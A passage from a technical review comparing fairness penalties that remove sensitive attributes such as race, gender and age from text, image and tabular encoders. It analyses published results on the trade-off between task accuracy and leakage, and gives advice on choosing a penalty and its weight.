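| Mutual information | 74.5 / 70.3 | 74.9 / 55.0 | 86.2 / 62.0 | 86.8 / 63.9 |
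| Sinkhorn | 73.8 / 54.3 | 78.4 / 52.3 | 80.2 / 52.4 | 80.7 / 51.7 |
| MMD | 71.0 / 56.2 | 80.0 / 52.4 | 85.2 / 54.4 | 85.7 / 51.4 |
| Gaussian Wasserstein | 72.3 / 54.2 | 79.0 / 53.0 | 84.3 / 52.1 | 83.7 / 51.7 |
| Jeffrey | 56.7 / 56.7 | 53.5 / 56.9 | 66.3 / 57.5 | 62.7 / 54.3 |
| Fisher-Rao | 57.4 / 57.4 | 60.0 / 60.0 | 64.4 / 56.5 | 62.1 / 58.1 |

In the sentiment experiment, the Sinkhorn divergence cut the attacker's accuracy from 76.7% to 54.3% and lowered the main-task score by 2.4 points. The adversary lowered the score by 1.3 points, but the attacker's accuracy was still 72.3%. MMD protected race almost as well as Sinkhorn but lowered the score by 5.2 points.

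Colombo and colleagues recommend Sinkhorn for pretrained encoders, but the results in the other three columns favour MMD. In those columns, MMD was 1.6 to 5.0 points more accurate than Sinkhorn on the main task, and the attacker was at most 2 points better at predicting the sensitive attribute with MMD than with Sinkhorn.

The order changes with the recurrent encoder.

| Penalty, with recurrent encoder | DIAL sentiment, race | DIAL mentions, race | PAN16 mentions, age |
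|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 / 68.7 | 77.5 / 66.1 | 85.7 / 60.0 |
| Adversary | 71.9 / 56.1 | 77.0 / 55.4 | 82.5 / 57.1 |
| Mutual information | 71.6 / 56.3 | 70.0 / 55.7 | 81.9 / 56.7 |
| Sinkhorn | 70.4 / 56.5 | 77.8 / 56.8 | 80.0 / 50.0 |
| MMD | 70.3 / 55.7 | 77.8 / 58.0 | 83.3 / 50.1 |
| Gaussian Wasserstein | 69.3 / 50.0 | 77.6 / 50.0 | 82.9 / 50.0 |
| Jeffrey | 70.0 / 54.1 | 73.4 / 53.3 | 81.3 / 53.8 |
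| Fisher-Rao | 57.6 / 52.0 | 75.6 / 53.6 | 63.3 / 50.0 |

(The published gender results for this encoder repeat the DIAL mention results almost row for row, probably through a copying error, so they are no use as evidence.)

On sentiment, the adversary beat Sinkhorn on both measures, so the advantage of fixed formulas over an adversary comes mainly from the BERT results. The Gaussian Wasserstein penalty looks best here, with an attacker at exactly 50.0% in all three columns. That figure is somewhat suspect, because an attacker that gives every tweet the same answer also scores 50.0% on balanced data, and it may do so when the encoder has shrunk its outputs. Shrinking the outputs lowers this penalty, and its weight was 10 in all three cases. Attacking the vectors again after standard scaling would show whether shrinking explains the result.

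### Why the Gaussian penalties failed on BERT

Colombo and colleagues write that all three Gaussian formulas could protect BERT's vectors only by ruining the main task. Their tables support this for Jeffrey and Fisher-Rao, but the Gaussian Wasserstein penalty did well at a weight of 0.01 and was more accurate than Sinkhorn on three of the four tasks. The failure they describe appears in training curves at a weight of 0.1, where the encoder never learned features that separate the main classes. This penalty sums squared differences over all of BERT's 768 coordinates, so a weight of 0.1 may have been too large.

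The values of the Jeffrey and Fisher-Rao penalties stopped falling early during training on BERT. This looks more like failed optimisation than a result of the Gaussian assumption, which makes the penalties miss any difference beyond means and variances. If those missed differences explained the results, the main task should have stayed accurate and the attacker should have succeeded, but both accuracies were poor.

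Sampling noise may be part of the cause. If both groups have the same normal distribution, a batch with 32 tweets from each gives an expected Jeffrey divergence of about 0.07 per coordinate. That is about 52 for BERT and 17 for the recurrent encoder's 256 coordinates, although the true value is zero. Both are enormous beside a classification loss of 0.69, and since the measure ignores scale, the encoder can't reduce them by shrinking its outputs. The recurrent encoder coped with its share under Jeffrey, so this can't be the full explanation. (In three of the four DIAL rows for these penalties with BERT, the two accuracies are identical to the decimal, so the exact figures may also contain copying errors.)

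### The abrupt change as the weight rises

With the recurrent encoder, the attacker's accuracy fell gradually as λ rose for most of the fixed-formula penalties, although raising λ above 10 brought no consistent improvement with MMD or Sinkhorn. The adversary broke down at λ = 10. BERT showed the steep transition described earlier, from light protection to failure on the main task, but MMD and Sinkhorn had a usable setting at λ = 0.1. Colombo and colleagues reported that this setting reduced main-task performance by less than 3%, but their table for DIAL shows drops of 1.7 to 5.2 points.

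The penalty's value was closely correlated with how much an attacker could recover for MMD, Sinkhorn and the Gaussian Wasserstein penalty, but not for the adversary or the mutual information estimator (see the section on penalties that need a second network). Each correlation is based on 50 checkpoints, five from each of ten training runs, with half the runs on each task. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so this is weaker evidence than 50 independent checkpoints would be. A developer choosing the penalty's weight can therefore use its value to help discard bad runs, but still needs an attacker to measure how much can be recovered.

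### What the study leaves open

All the data were balanced, with two groups and two labels. Small groups and unequal base rates would make real data harder for every penalty.

Colombo and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest leakage on validation data, regardless of its accuracy on the main task. As a result, their comparison shows the methods at different trade-offs between accuracy and leakage. On DIAL's mention task with BERT, for example, the mutual information estimator had 74.9% accuracy and 55.0% leakage, while the adversary had 82.2% accuracy and 75.3% leakage, so neither method was better on both measures. A fairer comparison would measure both methods' accuracy under the same leakage limit.

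The tables also have no error bars. If repeated runs of one method vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Several of the gaps between MMD, Sinkhorn and the Gaussian Wasserstein penalty are no larger than that. The gap of 16 to 18 points between the adversary and Sinkhorn or MMD on BERT and sentiment is far too large for this variation to explain, though tuning the adversary's learning rate and inner updates might have closed part of it.

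### The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty

Comparisons on tabular data mostly measure the fairness of decisions rather than leakage. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that act during training, found that HSIC gave the best overall trade-off between usefulness and fairness. In its plots, the results of adversarial training did not form a consistent curve.

In December 2025, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* proposed a penalty built from the same three average similarities as the MMD:

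CS = log E k(Z0, Z0′) + log E k(Z1, Z1′) − 2 · log E k(Z0, Z1)

The MMD is the distance between the groups' average features, while this penalty depends only on the angle between them. For the groups {0, 1} and {2, 3} with a kernel width of 1, the average kernel value is 0.80 within each group and 0.22 between the groups, which gives a penalty of 2.57. The gradient of the MMD vanishes when the groups are far apart, but the logarithm in this penalty prevents that. An encoder can still lower the penalty by shrinking its outputs. Dividing all four values by ten lowers it to 0.04, and the squared MMD is then also 0.04.

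The paper argues that the new penalty is better partly because it never exceeds the KL divergence between two Gaussian distributions. This is a weak reason, because a larger λ can offset a smaller penalty. The important property is how large the parity gap can still be when the penalty is small.

The experiments are more persuasive. They used ten random splits of each dataset and a grid search for every method. The penalty and the methods compared with it all acted on the classifier's predictions, except the MMD, which compared the encoder's vectors.

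| Penalty | Adult, gender: accuracy | Parity gap | Gap in true positive rates | COMPAS, race: accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 | 67.0% | 17.2 |
| Difference in mean predictions | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 | 65.0% | 8.7 |
| MMD | 81.9% | 2.5 | 17.5 | 64.4% | 4.4 |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 | 18.5 | 64.5% | 2.2 |
| Mutual information | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 | 67.2% | 5.6 |
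| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 | 65.6% | 1.8 |

The experiments compared the same six methods on Adult, COMPAS and census income data, using gender and race separately as the sensitive attribute. In all six cases, the new penalty gave a smaller parity gap than MMD or HSIC. It was more accurate than MMD in five cases and more accurate than HSIC in four. The penalty on mutual information gave the smallest parity gap in the four cases outside COMPAS.

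The penalties differ most in their effect on true positive rates. On Adult with gender as the sensitive attribute, the four older penalties widened the gap in true positive rates between men and women, while the new one cut it by 73%, although none of the five formulas uses the label. The theory in the paper doesn't explain this. The result also falls short of equalised odds, because Adult's unequal base rates and the accuracy and gaps in the table imply that the false positive rates of men and women differ by at least about 5 points.

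The MMD penalty acted on vectors and the new formula acted on predictions, so the comparison tests two changes at once. It also includes no attacker, which means it can't show which penalty an organisation should use for vectors it plans to release.

### Fair decisions from vectors that still leak

*FairNVT*, from April 2026, measured both decisions and leakage. It freezes a vision transformer, a large pretrained image network, and trains two small modules to produce two vectors for each image, one for the main task and one for the sensitive attribute. The method limits the length of the second vector, adds heavy Gaussian noise to it, joins it to the first and gives the result to the classifier. The loss penalises similarity between the two vectors, the HSIC between the task vector and the attribute, and the difference in mean predictions between the groups.

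On CelebA, with smiling as the task and gender as the sensitive attribute, the method raised accuracy from 89.6% to 93.1% and lowered the parity gap from 16.4 to 9.1 points. These are averages over three runs, and for each method the researchers reported the settings with the highest validation accuracy. The text experiments used the opposite selection rule, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

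Single runs with parts of the method switched off show that decisions and leakage can move separately.

| Penalty on predictions | Similarity and HSIC penalties | Noise | Accuracy | Parity gap | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 93.1% | 14.1 | 98.9% |
| Yes | No | No | 92.7% | 8.6 | 98.9% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 93.2% | 14.5 | 52.9% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 93.1% | 9.1 | 52.1% |

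The penalty on predictions reduced the parity gap but not leakage, while noise reduced only leakage. In the third row, the parity gap of 14.5 points means that the best attacker would have a balanced accuracy of at least (1 + 0.145)/2, or about 57%. The attacker with 52.9% accuracy therefore did not use all the available information about the sensitive attribute.

A second test in *FairNVT* confirms that the attacker was weak. The attacker predicted gender with 68.3% accuracy from the task vector alone, but with only 52.1% accuracy from the joined vector, which contains the task vector unchanged. A good attacker would have ignored the noisy half of the joined vector and reached at least 68.3%. Adding layers wasn't enough, since attackers with three and ten hidden layers reached at most 52.4%. Averaging 50 noisy versions of the same image raised the accuracy to 92.5%.

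Results on text are similar. With BERT on Bias in Bios, the Wasserstein method of *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* reached an accuracy of 82.4% and a fairness score of 89.0 (higher is fairer), with leakage of 96.5%. Replacing the attribute network's internal vectors with its yes-or-no predictions lowered leakage to 92.0% but also lowered the fairness score to 87.5. An organisation that judged either method only by its decisions could unknowingly release vectors that reveal gender almost perfectly.

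### Penalising only part of the vector

In *FairReL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied deepfake detection and found that a standard detector wrongly flagged real faces of Black women more than three times as often as those of White men. They argue that a penalty on the whole vector is not selective enough. Skin tone and face shape are coarse patterns, while traces of forgery tend to be small and local. Once the network has pooled these patterns into one vector, a penalty may remove both.

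Lu and colleagues' fake-face detector applies its penalties before the final vector and constrains less of the representation. One penalty splits the image features into coarse and fine bands and evens out the groups' average energy in the bands where it differs most. Another runs the network with only the small part of its weights that fine-tuning may change, and aligns the groups' mean vectors separately for real and fake faces. On datasets the detector hadn't encountered, Lu and colleagues report a 3.9% higher AUC (the probability that the detector ranks a random fake above a random real face) and a 10.2% smaller disparity in false positive rates than the best earlier fair detector. The design suits cases where the task is known in advance, but it leaves the frozen features alone and matches only averages, so there is little reason to expect the final vector to hide the group.

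### One encoder for many tables

All the methods so far train a new encoder for each dataset. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) build fairness into a model that needs no further training. A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained on many tables. It receives labelled rows of a new table as context and predicts the labels of other rows in one pass.

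The transformer was pretrained on 300,000 synthetic tables. For each table, the program picked a random column as the sensitive attribute, divided any continuous values into groups, and removed the column from the inputs. A gradient-reversal layer then trained the transformer to make that column hard to predict from its representations. At prediction time, the context rows must include the sensitive attribute, but the rows to be predicted don't need it.

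The main test covered 120 tasks built from US census data, with gender, age or race as the attribute.

| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Larger gap in true or false positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, without fairness training | 77.0% | 12.1 | 14.5 |
| XGBoost, without fairness training | 74.4% | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| Fair model, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| Fair model, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 6.3 | 7.6 |
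| Fair model, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Kenfack and colleagues used a small transformer, which accounts for part of the lost accuracy. On ten of the tasks, they compared it with the same transformer trained without the fairness parts. At λ = 0.7, the two had similar accuracy and the fair one had smaller gaps. Raising the penalty weight from 10 to 25 lowered accuracy by another 2.3 points and improved parity by only 0.4 points, so the heavier weight is hard to justify by that measure.

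They also tested the vectors themselves, on income data from Alabama. A newly trained classifier predicted the sensitive attribute with an AUC of 0.783 from the raw inputs, 0.746 from the ordinary transformer's vectors and 0.542 from those of the fair model at λ = 25, where 0.5 is chance. As evidence that the vectors remained useful, they report that the AUC for the label fell only from 0.834 to 0.805. But the 0.805 comes from the model with λ = 0.7, so the two results are for different vectors.

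Other classifiers trained on the fair vectors reached competitive trade-offs without retraining the encoder. A standard tool that removes only linear correlation with the attribute did well with logistic regression but made XGBoost's decisions much less fair, as would be expected if information about the attribute had survived in nonlinear form.

For a single known task, retraining can still be the better choice. With age as the attribute, classical models trained under an explicit fairness constraint had better trade-offs for equalised odds than the foundation model. One reason may be that its adversary doesn't receive the label.

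### Tests on language model embeddings

Recent work on text often freezes the language model and trains a small encoder on its embeddings, as in the repeated HSIC training of Akbari and colleagues. Their loss also rewards HSIC with the label, with the original embedding and with the input to the current round. The last two terms are included even when the label is available because some useful information shows up only weakly in the HSIC with the label, and the optimiser would otherwise discard it. Across several language models, removing the attribute did less harm to the embeddings of more capable ones, which Akbari and colleagues attribute to a cleaner separation between the attribute and everything else. In the 2022 experiments, BERT's vectors revealed more about race than the recurrent encoder's, so a stronger model may contain more sensitive information even if that information is easier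 to remove.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, replace the rounds with a single loss and don't use the main task label at all. Their encoder produces Z from a frozen embedding X, and a decoder reconstructs X from Z and S together. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the HSIC between Z and S. Giving S to the decoder follows from the identity behind Gupta and colleagues' bound. If Z is independent of S, then:

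I(X;Z) = I(X;Z|S) = H(X|S) − H(X|Z, S)

H(X|S) depends only on the data, so the encoder keeps the most information by making X as predictable as possible from Z and S. In the earlier tweet example, the two features are whether a tweet is conversational and whether it contains a slang word that all younger writers and no older ones use. If Z records only whether the tweet is conversational, the decoder can infer from the writer's age whether the slang word appears and reconstruct both features perfectly. Storing the word in Z would not improve the reconstruction and would raise the penalty.

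Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and Z is exactly independent of S, then Z is as informative as any representation independent of S can be. The proof assumes that everything in X apart from S is independent of S. Biographies violate this assumption because men and women are unevenly distributed across occupations. In a simulation, small departures from the assumption did only slight damage.

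On Bias in Bios with BERT embeddings, the method had a better trade-off between predicting occupation and hiding gender than Akbari and colleagues' method, even when theirs used the occupation labels. Using the labels shouldn't make the best achievable encoder worse, so the method probably did better because its simpler loss is easier to optimise.

### Choosing a penalty and its weight

The published rankings depend on the encoder, the dataset and the rule for selecting models, so they are useful only for making a shortlist. For a pretrained text encoder, a reasonable shortlist is MMD or HSIC, Sinkhorn and the Gaussian Wasserstein penalty on normalised vectors, with an adversary for comparison. If the organisation will never release the vectors, a penalty on predictions, such as Cauchy-Schwarz, also belongs on the list.

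Each candidate penalty then needs the same number of settings. Weights spaced by a factor of ten are too coarse. On Adult, for example, raising the Cauchy-Schwarz weight from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the parity gap from 6.7 to 2.8 points, but raising it again to 0.1 made fairness clearly worse. Nine weights from 0.001 to 10, each about three times the last, will usually show where the abrupt change lies, and a finer search can then cover that range. Batch size has to stay fixed. In *FairNVT*, with age as the attribute, halving the batch from 256 to 128 images changed the parity gap from 22.9 to 12.3 points.

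Every setting also needs several random seeds. *FairNVT* reports a gap of 22.9 points for that age task, with a standard deviation of 1.5 over three runs, but elsewhere reports a gap of 15.8 points for a model trained on the same task with settings it describes as the best. Testing five seeds at each of nine weights takes 45 runs per penalty. Colombo and colleagues needed three hours per run for BERT, so at that rate each penalty would take 135 hours on one GPU, not counting any attacks.

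The results go on two plots, one of main task accuracy against the strongest attacker's balanced accuracy, the other of main task accuracy against the parity gap. If the goal is equalised odds, the second plot should show the gaps in true and false positive rates. Each seed should have its own point, because an average can hide a run that failed. An imaginary set of validation results shows why:

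| λ | Main task accuracy | Attacker, average of five seeds | Attacker, worst seed | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 81% | 68% | 71% | 9 points |
| 0.1 | 79% | 56% | 57% | 5 points |
| 0.3 | 78% | 55% | 66% | 4 points |
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 53% | 1 point |

0.1 is a better choice than 0.3 if the organisation decided beforehand that no attacker may exceed 58%. Both meet that limit on average, and 0.3 has the smaller parity gap, but one of the five encoders trained at 0.3 leaks badly, so a retrained encoder might too. If the vectors will stay inside one system and only the parity gap matters, 0.3 is reasonable, provided the gap is small for every seed.

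Which penalty performs best can depend on the limit set on the attacker's accuracy. In Colombo and colleagues' results for BERT on PAN16, with age as the sensitive attribute, MMD performs best under a limit of 55%, scoring 85.2% on the main task. MMD does not meet a limit of 53%, and the Gaussian Wasserstein penalty then performs best, at 84.3%. An organisation should therefore set its limit before looking at the plots, choose the penalty and weight on validation data, and then run the attackers once more on people whose data played no part in the choice.
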